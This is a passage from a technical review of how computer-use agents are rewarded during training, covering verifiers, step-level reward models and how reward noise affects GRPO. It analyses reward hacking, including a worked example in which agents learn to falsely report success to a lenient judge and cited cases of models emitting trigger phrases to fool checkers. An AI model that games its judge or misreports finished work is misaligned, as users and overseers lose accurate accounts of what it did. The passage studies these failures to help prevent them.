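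Token use also varies widely between tasks. With GPT-5.5, Shi and colleagues' verifier used a median of 14,900 tokens but a mean of 59,500, because a few investigations ran very long. A judge that saw two screenshots used about 3,000 tokens. Reading a file with a command is usually quicker than finding it by clicking, and shell commands made up 83% of this verifier's tool calls.

Probes can also damage the work they inspect. Shi and colleagues ran the task's checker after each verifier had finished. It found 171 successes after the record-only judges, but only 152 to 164 after the interactive verifiers. Some of the difference may come from variation between replays, but Shi and colleagues say that the verifiers themselves may alter the environment. Checking in this order can also overstate a verifier's accuracy, because a verifier that breaks a successful result and then reports a failure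 is counted as correct. Wang and colleagues avoid this in training by recording the outcome before the Probe starts.

Most of the safeguards are instructions to a model. ProRe instructs its reasoner to ignore anything its explorer caused, such as an accidental save, and VeriCUA instructs its Probe not to save, edit or delete. The verifier by Sun, Yu and colleagues has firmer limits when it inspects a machine. It can use only approved commands, software rejects arguments that could run other commands, and the system compares the relevant files before and after each check.

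A verifier can do more harm when it uses real accounts. To confirm a purchase on the order page, it would need access to the user's account, where a wrong click could cancel the order or place another. Even opening a message may mark it as read. A snapshot can restore a virtual machine, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment on someone else's server. Cui and colleagues list deleted files, changed settings and breaches of privacy among the risks, and recommend isolated environments with limited permissions. For a shop, limited permissions could mean a login that can view orders but can't place or cancel them.

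## Can each step be rewarded instead of the whole trajectory?

Even a correct outcome reward doesn't show which actions led to the result. Identifying those actions is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. Process reward models try to solve it by scoring each step.

### One wrong click in 30 steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest bill in a mail folder and enter the total in a budget spreadsheet. The folder holds two bills, dated 3/1/2024 and 12/1/2024. At step 8 of 30, the agent opens the March bill. It then copies the total, finds the right cell, pastes the number and saves the file without another mistake, so the attempt fails only because of the click at step 8.

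In a GRPO group of eight attempts with three successes, each failure has an advantage of about −0.77. Training on a failed 30-step attempt therefore makes every step less likely, including the 29 that the agent carried out correctly.

Comparing attempts partly corrects this, because good steps also occur in successful attempts, while the wrong click occurs only in failed ones. But if all eight attempts fail, the policy learns nothing, whether an attempt went wrong at step 8 or step 29.

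### Why steps are harder to label than outcomes

Opening the March bill immediately looks like progress because the agent clicks an email and it opens. For other actions, the evidence appears only many steps later. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *StainFlow* that a useful action may be verifiable only afterwards, and that successful trajectories also contain redundant actions.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a successful run with wasted steps. An agent had to fill a spreadsheet column with "No. 1", "No. 2" and so on. When it first tried automatic filling, it missed the small handle it had to drag, and a stray click opened an unrelated desktop view. The agent closed that view, tried again and succeeded. If every step of a successful run counted as good, the stray click would earn a reward.

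People also need a rule for labeling the steps that follow a mistake. If an agent copies the March total by mistake and then pastes it into the right cell, the paste is done correctly but enters the wrong number. For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result, so a detour the agent recovered from counted as correct. A team that wanted efficient agents might label the same detour as wrong.

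In mathematics, researchers can estimate a step's value by restarting from it many times and counting how often the solution is correct. According to *PROGRM* (2025), which presents a reward model based on task progress, this is impractical for GUI tasks because the simulators are resource-intensive and often can't return quickly to an earlier state.

### Labels from people

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people label steps directly. They collected 52,000 interactions, each with an instruction, a screen and an action. Half came from agents' attempts at AndroidWorld tasks and covered every stage of a long task. The other half were single steps from AndroidControl, which covers more apps. Annotators marked whether each action helped or hurt, or pressed "unsure" to discard it. The researchers then had GPT-4o write a reason for each label, and trained a 7B model to write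 the reason before giving its verdict.

To measure the value of human labels, Chen and colleagues also trained versions on labels from GPT-4o. They used each version to choose among three candidate actions at every step on AndroidWorld, where the agent alone completed 32.8% of tasks:

| Source of labels | Labels correct | Reward model accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
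| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Better labels produced a more accurate reward model. Their effect on the agent is less certain, since the last two rows differ by only two of 116 tasks. A test on AndroidControl also suggests that much of the gain from ranking candidate actions comes from having several candidates. The agent matched the recorded action type 77.4% of the time with no ranking, 80.8% when it ranked three candidates itself, and 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd ranked them.

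GUI-Shepherd judges an action from the screen as it was before the action, so it can't use later evidence. It could reject the March bill if the mail list showed both dates, but it couldn't detect whether a click had registered.

### Checklists, progress and milestones

Web-Shepherd, a reward model for web agents, scores steps against a checklist of subgoals. For the bill task, the list might include opening the latest bill and copying its total. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *PRO-CUA* that Web-Shepherd is mainly used to choose actions while the agent runs. This use leaves the policy unchanged, and a single error in ranking actions can determine what the agent does next.

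Both checklists and human labels require someone, or some model, to decide what a good step is. The method in *PROGRM* derives this from successful attempts instead:

1. It collects successful attempts at the same task and groups the similar ones.
2. Within each group, it finds the longest sequence of actions that the attempts share, in the same order but not necessarily back to back. This sequence is the recipe.
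3. It matches any other attempt to the recipe which that attempt completes most fully.
4. A step that matches position *κ* in a recipe of length *L* gets a progress value of *κ*/*L*. A step that matches nothing keeps the previous value.

A model learns to predict these values, and the reward for a step is the progress it adds:

r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

A wasted step gets no reward, while a failed attempt still gets some for the progress it made. But the labeling rule gives too much credit to a run that opens the wrong bill. Suppose the recipe is to open the folder, open the latest bill, copy the total, paste it and save. The failed run matches every action except the second, so its progress values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The wrong click gets no reward, as it should, but copying the wrong total gets 0.4 and the run ends at full progress. The rule works better for attempts that stop early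 than for attempts with one wrong choice in the middle. Similarly, some trained agents gave an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up, and the reward model sometimes scored this highly.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method that requires the agent to reach milestones in order. A language model lists the milestones from a successful attempt and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. At each step, a text-similarity model compares a description of the action with the next milestone. If they are similar enough, the agent gets credit and moves on to the milestone after that. In the bill task, the failed run should get stuck at "open the latest bill", but a description such as "open the bill in the list" might be close enough to pass.

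In a successful attempt, ADMIRE gives the extra reward only to steps that reach a milestone, so detours get none of it. In a failed attempt, it gives every step a reward equal to the fraction of milestones reached, plus a bonus for the steps that reached them. If the failed run reached one milestone of five, all 30 steps would earn 0.2, including the wrong click. This ranks failed attempts by how far they got, but it doesn't single out the step that went wrong.

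### Tracking items and comparing screens

Recipes and milestones tend to favor the routes that earlier attempts took. StainFlow instead follows the items a task involves, such as the latest bill, its total and the spreadsheet cell. A vision-language model checks every screenshot for each item and updates a value that Hao and colleagues call its stain:

s_t = c_t if the item is visible, and γ·s_{t−1} if it is not

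Here c_t is the model's confidence that it has recognized the item, and γ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, the stain value of an item recognized with confidence 0.9 drops to 0.72 one step after the item leaves the screen. High stain values and sharp changes in them mark possible key steps. To verify a key step, the system retrieves other steps, however distant, in which the same items were prominent. For example, when the agent pastes the total, the system could retrieve the mail list from 15 steps earlier. The step's reward combines the current stain values with a bonus for verified key steps.

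*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) judges each action by comparing the screenshots before and after it. An image encoder converts both screenshots into numerical features, and the model focuses on the regions where the features changed most. It uses these changes, the action and the instruction to predict whether the action worked, how much progress it made and what type of error occurred.

Qian built the training labels automatically from about 202,000 examples. Steps from successful runs counted as good, even wasted ones. Bad examples came from swapping in the wrong action or the wrong second screenshot, from pairs of nearly identical screenshots, and from failed runs after they seemed to diverge from a successful one. VisCritic reached an F1 of 84.6, compared with 66.2 for a text-based critic with the same language model. This approach should work well for catching clicks that miss their target.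 It is less suited to catching an agent that opens the wrong bill, because the wrong bill opens just as cleanly as the right one. Qian uses VisCritic to check an agent's actions as it works, not to train the agent.

### Judging actions in groups

Shang and colleagues divide a run into groups of consecutive steps that serve the same subgoal, such as finding the latest bill or entering its total. A model finds the boundaries by reading the instruction and the agent's text. For each action, it judges separately whether the action did what the agent intended and whether it helped the subgoal. The model would label opening the March bill "completed" but "harmful", and a fixed table converts that pair of labels to a score of 0.

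Each group gets a score in the same way, and a last pass revises the group scores in light of the whole run. The reward for an action is

r = r_action × (0.1 + 0.9 × r_group)

An action that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 if its group scores 1, but only 0.37 if its group scores 0.4. A well-executed step therefore gets little reward if it belongs to a subgoal that didn't help.

Shang and colleagues tested this method on the 346 key steps that people had labeled in CUARewardBench. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, it agreed with the human labels on 81.2% of steps. Agreement fell to 75.4% when the whole run formed one group and to 73.4% with fixed windows of five screenshots. Grouping used about 70,000 tokens per trajectory, compared with 26,000 for a simple prompt. Three votes with the simple prompt used slightly more tokens than grouping but reached only 73.4% agreement.

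The method disagreed with people on 65 steps. In 27 of them the model lacked enough knowledge of the application, and in 15 it misread the screen or the effect of an action. In one failure, which involved two emails with the same dates as the bill example, the model treated 3/1/2024 as later than 12/1/2024 and gave the wrong click a score of 1.0.

### Comparing actions without carrying them out

In all of these methods, the steps being scored come from different points in different attempts. PRO-CUA compares alternative actions from the same screen:

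1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and the system saves each screen with the history that led to it.
2. For each saved screen, the agent proposes several next actions, none of which it carries out.
3. A reward model reads the instruction and history, looks at a screenshot marked where the proposed action would click, and accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. GRPO compares the proposals for that screen and updates the policy. The whole cycle runs ten times.

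Suppose the agent proposes eight actions for the mail list, three of which open the December bill. If the reward model scores all eight correctly, those three each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77, regardless of what happened at the other 29 steps. But the reward model has to predict an action's value without seeing its result.

An older method of step-level training rewards a proposal only if it matches the action recorded in a successful attempt. On screens from successful attempts, where both methods apply, He and colleagues compared matching with reward models. On WebVoyager, matching raised a 4B agent's success rate from 27.5% to 34.7%, while reward models raised it to between 36.6% and 36.8%. PRO-CUA can also learn from failed attempts in which the agent finished and gave an answer, and including these raised the success rate to 42.4%. On Online-Mind2Web,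 however, the full method scored 28.8%, slightly below the 29.9% for matching.

GPT-5 judged success in all these tests, so some of the gain may come from behavior that a model judge tends to mark as successful even when it isn't. He and colleagues also didn't compare PRO-CUA with reinforcement learning on whole-trajectory outcomes. Their results suggest that a reward model works better than matching recorded actions, but they don't show whether step rewards work better than outcome rewards.

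### How often can a model find the wrong step?

CUAStepBench has human labels for 5,634 steps. Only about 500 of those steps are errors, so a model that labeled every step correct would be right 91% of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore measure precision, recall and F1 on the error steps alone.

The best step-level F1 in the comparison is 45.7, from SeekJudge running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 48.7% precision and 43.0% recall. It finds about 215 of the 500 errors, misses about 285, and wrongly flags about 225 correct steps. That is about 510 mistakes in total, compared with 500 for a program that never flags anything. Its flags are still far more informative than chance, and flagging every step would give an F1 of about 16.

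In a 30-step run with one wrong click, a judge with these rates has a 43% chance of catching the click. It would also flag one or two of the 29 good steps on average. If each flag lowered a step's reward, the judge would penalize more good steps than bad ones in a typical run.

Other judges strike a different balance between missed errors and false flags. With Qwen3.6-27B, Shang and colleagues' method finds 57% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags are correct, for an F1 of 40.1. The trained SeekJudge-9B finds 33% of the errors and has an F1 of 38.0. These results probably understate performance on ordinary runs, since the benchmark favors uncertain cases. The benchmark also has no human step-level score for comparison.

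Training can average out some of a judge's random errors, but errors caused by gaps in what it has learned about an application are more likely to repeat. For example, a judge that has learned the wrong menu for speaker notes will penalize an agent every time it opens the right one.

### Step scores in SeekJudge's reward

When SeekJudge, which judges runs from a text timeline and selected screenshots, serves as a reward, Wan and colleagues combine its score for the whole trajectory with its scores for the steps:

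R = S_trajectory + (2/N) × (sum of the N step scores)

A step score ranges from −0.15 for a seriously wrong action to +0.15 for completing a sub-goal. In a 30-step run, one wrong click lowers R by 2 × 0.15 / 30, or 0.01. GRPO then gives every step of the run the same advantage, so the step scores help rank attempts but don't penalize the wrong click more than the other steps.

Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, with three versions of this reward:

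| Reward from SeekJudge | Test success |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for the trajectory | 35.9% |
| Continuous score for the trajectory | 33.6% |
| Continuous score plus step scores | 38.8% |

Adding step scores to the continuous reward raised success by 5.2 points, but a yes-or-no reward was only 2.9 points behind that combination. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about two points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8. The experiment is weak evidence for adding step scores and no evidence for preferring a continuous trajectory score on its own. It covers only one agent and one application.

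Another version rewards each step separately by adding twice its own score to R. The wrong click then loses 0.30 directly, about 30 times its effect on the shared reward. Wan and colleagues tried this with two agents on three groups of tasks each and found no consistent gain. Compared with the shared reward, test success changed by −10.0 to +10.3 points, with an average loss of about 1.6. Inaccurate step scores may explain this, since SeekJudge-9B misses two thirds of the errors on CUAStepBench and this version relies much more heavily on each score.

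### Adding to the outcome reward or replacing it

In several experiments, step rewards did better than outcome rewards alone:

| Method and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | With step rewards | Use of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 37.0% | 40.5% | Replace the outcome reward |
| PROGRM, tasks in the WikiHow app | 56.0% | 58.7% | 59.3% | Replace the outcome reward |
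| ADMIRE with a 7B agent, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 44.0% | Added to the checker's reward |
| Adaptive groups, three OSWorld applications | 22.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% | Added to the outcome reward |

StainFlow also adds its step rewards to a checker's verdict. Hao and colleagues report a 3.2% relative gain in success rate after reinforcement learning, which would raise a 50% rate to 51.6%. PRO-CUA uses only step rewards, while SeekJudge supplies both the trajectory score and the step scores without a checker.

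Every comparison in the table shows an improvement, but the improvements are small. GUI-Shepherd's advantage is about four tasks, ADMIRE's is five and PROGRM's is one. PROGRM's success rate rose to 62.0% when the labels came from milestones built into the benchmark, which suggests that its automatic labels are a weak point. For adaptive groups, the figures are averages of three evaluations with standard deviations of more than five points. More than half of the test tasks were also used in training. On the 65 tasks not used in training, the average was 9.2% with step rewards and 6.2% without, a difference of two tasks.

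Methods that add to a checker's reward provide little evidence about tasks without a checker. PROGRM replaces the outcome reward during reinforcement learning, but building its recipes still requires knowing which earlier attempts succeeded. GUI-Shepherd avoids this requirement by using human labels, half of which came from AndroidWorld, the benchmark Chen and colleagues tested it on.

### Do more rewards give the policy more to exploit?

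Zheng and colleagues object that step rewards from a model are open to reward hacking. An action can run correctly and look sensible without bringing the task closer to completion, and an agent may learn to collect rewards for such actions. To earn an undeserved outcome reward, the agent has to mislead the judge about the whole attempt, but step rewards give it another opportunity at every step. If each approved step earned one point and nothing else counted, 30 approved steps that made no progress would earn three times as much as finishing the task in ten.

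Reward design can prevent this exploit. Wan and colleagues average the step scores, so a run doesn't score higher just for being longer. PROGRM's rewards add up to the difference between final and initial progress, so an agent that goes back and forth gains nothing overall if the progress estimates are right. ADMIRE reduces the weight of its milestone rewards as training continues, until the outcome matters most. Other exploits may remain. Part of StainFlow's reward depends on how visible the task's items are, so an agent might benefit from lingering on a screen that shows them.

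Accepting this risk is easiest to justify when success is rare. Shang and colleagues chose training tasks according to whether the untrained agent could solve them within 32 attempts. If the agent succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 78% of the time. In those groups, step rewards could still favor the attempts that got further.

A checker can offset a wrong step score only when the group contains a success. Shang and colleagues add half of a step's standardized score to its outcome advantage. In a group of eight attempts with three successes, each step in a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.77, so its score must be more than 1.5 standard deviations above average to make its total advantage positive. When all eight attempts fail, step rewards are most useful because they provide the only training signal, but the checker can't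 offset their errors.

Experiments have not settled which effect is larger. Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with an ordinary process reward. On AndroidWorld, a 7B agent did worse with the process reward than with the outcome reward (36.2% against 39.7%), but a 3B agent did slightly better (27.5% against 26.7%). On a second benchmark, the 7B agent did better with the process reward (58.8% against 51.1%). These mixed results suggest that step rewards do not always lead to damaging exploits.

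On AndroidWorld's hard tasks, where success is rarest, ADMIRE reached 19.0% (about four of 21 tasks). The outcome reward reached 9.5% (about two tasks), below the untrained agent's 14.3% (about three), and the process reward brought no improvement. This is consistent with the case for step rewards, but the gaps between these scores are only about one or two tasks.

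## How much reward noise can reinforcement learning absorb?

A reward model can be wrong fairly often and still train a better agent, as long as its errors are random. Reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, so these errors mostly just slow learning down. Averaging doesn't help when the reward model keeps accepting the same kind of failure, because the agent can learn to fail in that way more often.

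### From two error rates to one number

Let *a* be the reward model's false-positive rate and *b* its false-negative rate. Suppose for now that *a* is the same for every failed attempt and *b* for every successful one. A real success then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a failure earns *a*. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a judge accepts successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. It is 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, and negative when it accepts failures more often.

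GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. If a share *s* of the attempts succeed, the mean is a + Js on average, which leaves an average of J(1 − s) for a success and −Js for a failure. The constant *a* cancels, so an undeserved reward that every attempt is equally likely to get has no effect on these averages, and the error rates affect them only through J.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which brings the error rates back in. That standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + Js is the share of attempts the judge accepts. The gap between the average advantages of a success and a failure is then J/σ, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?*. Correct verdicts would give a gap of 1/√(s(1 − s)), so the fraction of the signal that remains after normalization is

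J × √(s(1 − s)) / √(q(1 − q))

This is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, and it depends on how often the agent succeeds. When successes are rare, false positives make accepted attempts much more common than real successes. That raises σ, and dividing by σ then shrinks the signal further. The formula holds for large groups, and results from a group of eight will vary around it.

### What the published error rates imply

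The recalls that Sun and colleagues measured against human labels on OSReward are enough to calculate J, which equals success recall plus failure recall minus 1. The last two columns use the full-set recalls and assume that 10% of the agent's attempts succeed:

| Judge | J, full set | J, hard set | Signal left after normalization | Accepted attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.32 | 20% |
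| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 51% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 48% |

On the hard set, Qwen's verdicts contain almost no information about which attempts succeeded. The set has 86 successes, and if Qwen had rejected one more of them, J would have been negative.

When most attempts fail, GPT-5.2 keeps slightly more of the signal after normalization than OS-Shepherd, despite its lower J, because it accepts 8% of failures and OS-Shepherd accepts 14%. If half the attempts succeeded, OS-Shepherd would keep more, 0.73 against 0.66. The best choice of judge may therefore change during training as the agent succeeds more often.

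### Training only on accepted attempts

Rejection sampling trains only on accepted attempts, so what matters is precision, the last column of the table:

precision = s(1 − b) / (s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a)

If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, Qwen accepts about 99 of the successes and 406 of the 900 failures, so only 20% of the training examples show the task done correctly. OS-Shepherd accepts about 87 successes and 126 failures, which gives 41%. If half the attempts had succeeded, the figures would be 69% for Qwen and 86% for OS-Shepherd.

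Reinforcement learning can tolerate the 126 wrongly accepted failures better than rejection sampling can, because it also learns to avoid the 774 failures that OS-Shepherd rejects. Rejection sampling discards the rejected failures but still trains on the wrongly accepted ones.

Rejection sampling with a noisy judge can still improve an agent. If a model reproduced its accepted attempts exactly, its success rate would rise from 10% to 20% with Qwen as the judge and to 41% with OS-Shepherd. The odds of success grow by a factor of (1 − b)/a, where a is the judge's false-positive rate and b is its false-negative rate. This factor is about 2.2 for Qwen and 6.2 for OS-Shepherd. Halving a low false-positive rate doubles the factor but barely changes J = 1 − a − b, so J understates the value of a strict judge for rejection sampling.

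Li and colleagues recommend a similar trade in reinforcement learning. They argue that once a judge accepts most successes, it is worth losing a little recall to remove a larger number of false positives, especially early in training or on hard tasks. If recall falls too far, the agent rarely gets a reward for good work and learns slowly and erratically.

### Does noise change the result or only the speed?

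Rad and colleagues model how the probability of a bad answer, *p*, changes during GRPO training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, *p* falls toward 0. If J is 0, *p* stays where it is, and if J is negative, *p* rises toward 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, and estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

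They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem. They graded each attempt as correct or incorrect using unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs, and then flipped some of the grades at random. The table shows the share of 594 new problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

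| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but it is not clear that noise leaves the final result unchanged when J is positive, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues also switched off the penalty that GRPO normally applies when the policy drifts from its reference copy. Their analysis shows that with the penalty on, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so more training might never close the gap.

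At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this agrees with their predicted rates of convergence, but those rates imply the opposite late in training, when errors should disappear faster without false negatives. Normalization is a better explanation. For groups of eight at the untrained model's success rate, the average advantage gap is about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. Under the theory, false negatives should therefore do less damage early in training, the stage these runs covered.

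### Flipping whole groups and single attempts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of 16 attempts with probability *p*, which ranged from 5% to 50%.

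With up to 20% noise, the score averaged over two late checkpoints was within one point of the noise-free 89.0%, and with 30% noise it was about two points lower. Each setting had three to six runs, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points. The best score in each run averaged 90.0% without noise, 81.7% at 40% noise and 59.9% at 50%.

At 50% noise, J is 0, yet the model still improved on its untrained score of 48.7%. One reason is that the noise did not affect a separate penalty for failing to produce a block of code. Some of the gains at every noise level may therefore come from learning the format.

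Reversing a whole group's rewards turns every advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*, which has the correct sign whenever *p* is below one half. Errors on single attempts also scramble the order within a group, and they were more harmful. At 10% noise, the best score was 89.1% with whole groups flipped, 86.4% with single attempts flipped, and 85.4% with individual test results flipped. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

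When a computer-use judge misreads one screenshot, the error affects a single attempt, so the smaller losses from group noise probably understate the harm. A judge that misunderstands the task may get the whole group wrong, but it would more likely accept or reject every attempt than reverse every verdict. The agent would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt received the same verdict.

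Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30B judge, the trained model reached 87.1%. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 70.4% early, then declined to 65.2% while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the small one had lower precision. Each judge scored a different model's output in a single run, so the experiment doesn't show which property of the small judge caused the decline. A trial on graduate-level science questions, again with one run per setting, found no loss even at 30% group noise.

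### Where the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies found that many of the apparent contradictions arise because studies use "noise" to mean different things. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so the errors were systematic and rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, by up to 9.8 points.

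Tolerance to random errors also varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4. In other experiments, which used a fixed amount of training and left out the usual clipping of updates, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the same mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. J is 0 for random rewards, so the theory predicts no improvement. Researchers have proposed that clipping strengthens habits the model already had, or that the model had seen the test questions before, since it could complete many of them from their opening words. Gains on a familiar benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a reward was accurate.

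Gupta and Joshi also leave open whether developers should aim for high precision or a high J. They cite Plesner and colleagues in favor of precision, but Plesner and colleagues now say their experiments can't settle the question. When the noise in those experiments covers whole groups, swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. The OSReward figures suggest that the better target depends on the training method and on how often the agent succeeds.

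Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model larger than 32B. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which the verifier judged an agent's work. Computer-use attempts are longer and more expensive, and the evidence for judging them is often incomplete, so a noise level that was harmless on Python problems may be harmful there.

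### When errors depend on what the agent does

The derivation of J assumed that every failed attempt has the same chance of acceptance. That assumption fails for computer-use judges, which mostly err by accepting unfinished work that looks complete, and an agent can produce more work like that.

Suppose an agent at first succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a difficult task, fails but reports success in another 10%, and fails and admits it in the remaining 80%. The judge accepts 87% of the real successes, 95% of the false reports and 4% of the admitted failures. It could accept false reports more often than real successes because the false reports come with tidier accounts and some real successes leave no proof on the screen.

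These rates are invented, but the averages they produce are realistic. The judge is right on 86% of attempts and accepts 14% of all failures, much like OS-Shepherd-9B on OSReward. Now suppose that each round of training makes the agent reproduce its accepted attempts in the same proportions:

| Rounds of training | Real success | False report | Admitted failure | J for the current attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
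| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 45% | 54% | 1% | −0.07 |
| 10 | 29% | 71% | 0% | −0.08 |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 0% | −0.08 |

Training looks successful at first because it removes the failures that the agent admits. After that, the agent can raise its reward only by replacing real successes with false reports. By round 20, the judge accepts 94% of attempts, but only 15% of them succeed.

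GRPO also favors false reports over real successes. At the start, the average advantage is +1.60 for a real success and +1.79 for a false report, so both become more common. By round 2, the average reward is 0.91 and a real success earns only 0.87, so its advantage is negative.

Rad and colleagues' theory still predicts the right direction in every round, because real success stops growing once J turns negative. But J can change during training, so it would be a mistake to measure it beforehand and assume it stays the same. Their equations allow the error rates to change over time, but their experiments kept those rates fixed.

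The outcome depends on how often the judge accepts real successes compared with the failures most likely to pass. If it accepted both 87% of the time, the agent would level off at 50% real success. If it accepted those failures less often than real successes, the agent would eventually favor real success. On OSReward's hard set, Qwen3-VL-235B accepted failures almost as often as successes, so it would give an agent almost no incentive to prefer real success to a convincing failure.

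### Plateau and collapse in a controlled test

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker to which they deliberately added specific errors. With the unaltered checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

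False positives that the model could trigger were far more harmful. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with the unaltered checker.

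Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, it is

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs *y* that contain *t*

where A* is the advantage that correct verdicts would give. "Certainly" tends to appear in answers that are at least as good as average, so rewarding it does limited damage. A trigger that is common at the start and appears in worse answers leads to collapse. A rare trigger of this kind usually fades away before the model learns to use it. In the three-way example, false reports are common and always wrong, which is the combination that leads to collapse.

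The initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models would do. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Accepting only those on one side produced fewer false positives at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now consistently pushed their answers in one direction.

The same thing can happen with judges that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) in which the judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

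Predictable false negatives were much less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. A computer-use judge that rejects work without visible proof might similarly teach an agent the useful habit of opening the saved file before it stops. But if a judge rejects every attempt in some application, the agent can't learn to use that application.

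### Correcting for known errors

If a developer knows the error rates, it is possible to adjust the reward so that its average is correct. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with an agent from the UI-TARS family. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, reads the instruction and the final screenshot and gives a verdict *r* of 1 or 0. They replace it with

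r̂ = (r − a) / J

With OS-Shepherd's error rates, an accepted attempt would earn 1.18 and a rejected one −0.19. Real successes would then earn 1 on average, and real failures 0.

Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux on tasks held out from training, then trained the agent with PPO. With a separate agent for each system, success rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena and from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld. The average gain was 12.6 points, of which 5.1 came from correcting for the judge's errors and the rest from its raw verdicts.

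The correction can't add information that the verdicts lack. With Qwen3-VL-235B's hard-set rates, J is so small that an accepted attempt would earn about +12 and a rejected one about −490, and chance would dominate training. In GRPO, the formula has no effect if the developer applies it before normalization, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling. Other researchers have therefore applied corrections after normalization.

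The larger problem is that the formula uses fixed error rates. In the three-way example, it would start with J = 0.73 and still give false reports a higher average reward than real successes, because it doesn't change which of the two averages is higher. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it had the true error rates. They found no test of these corrections against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

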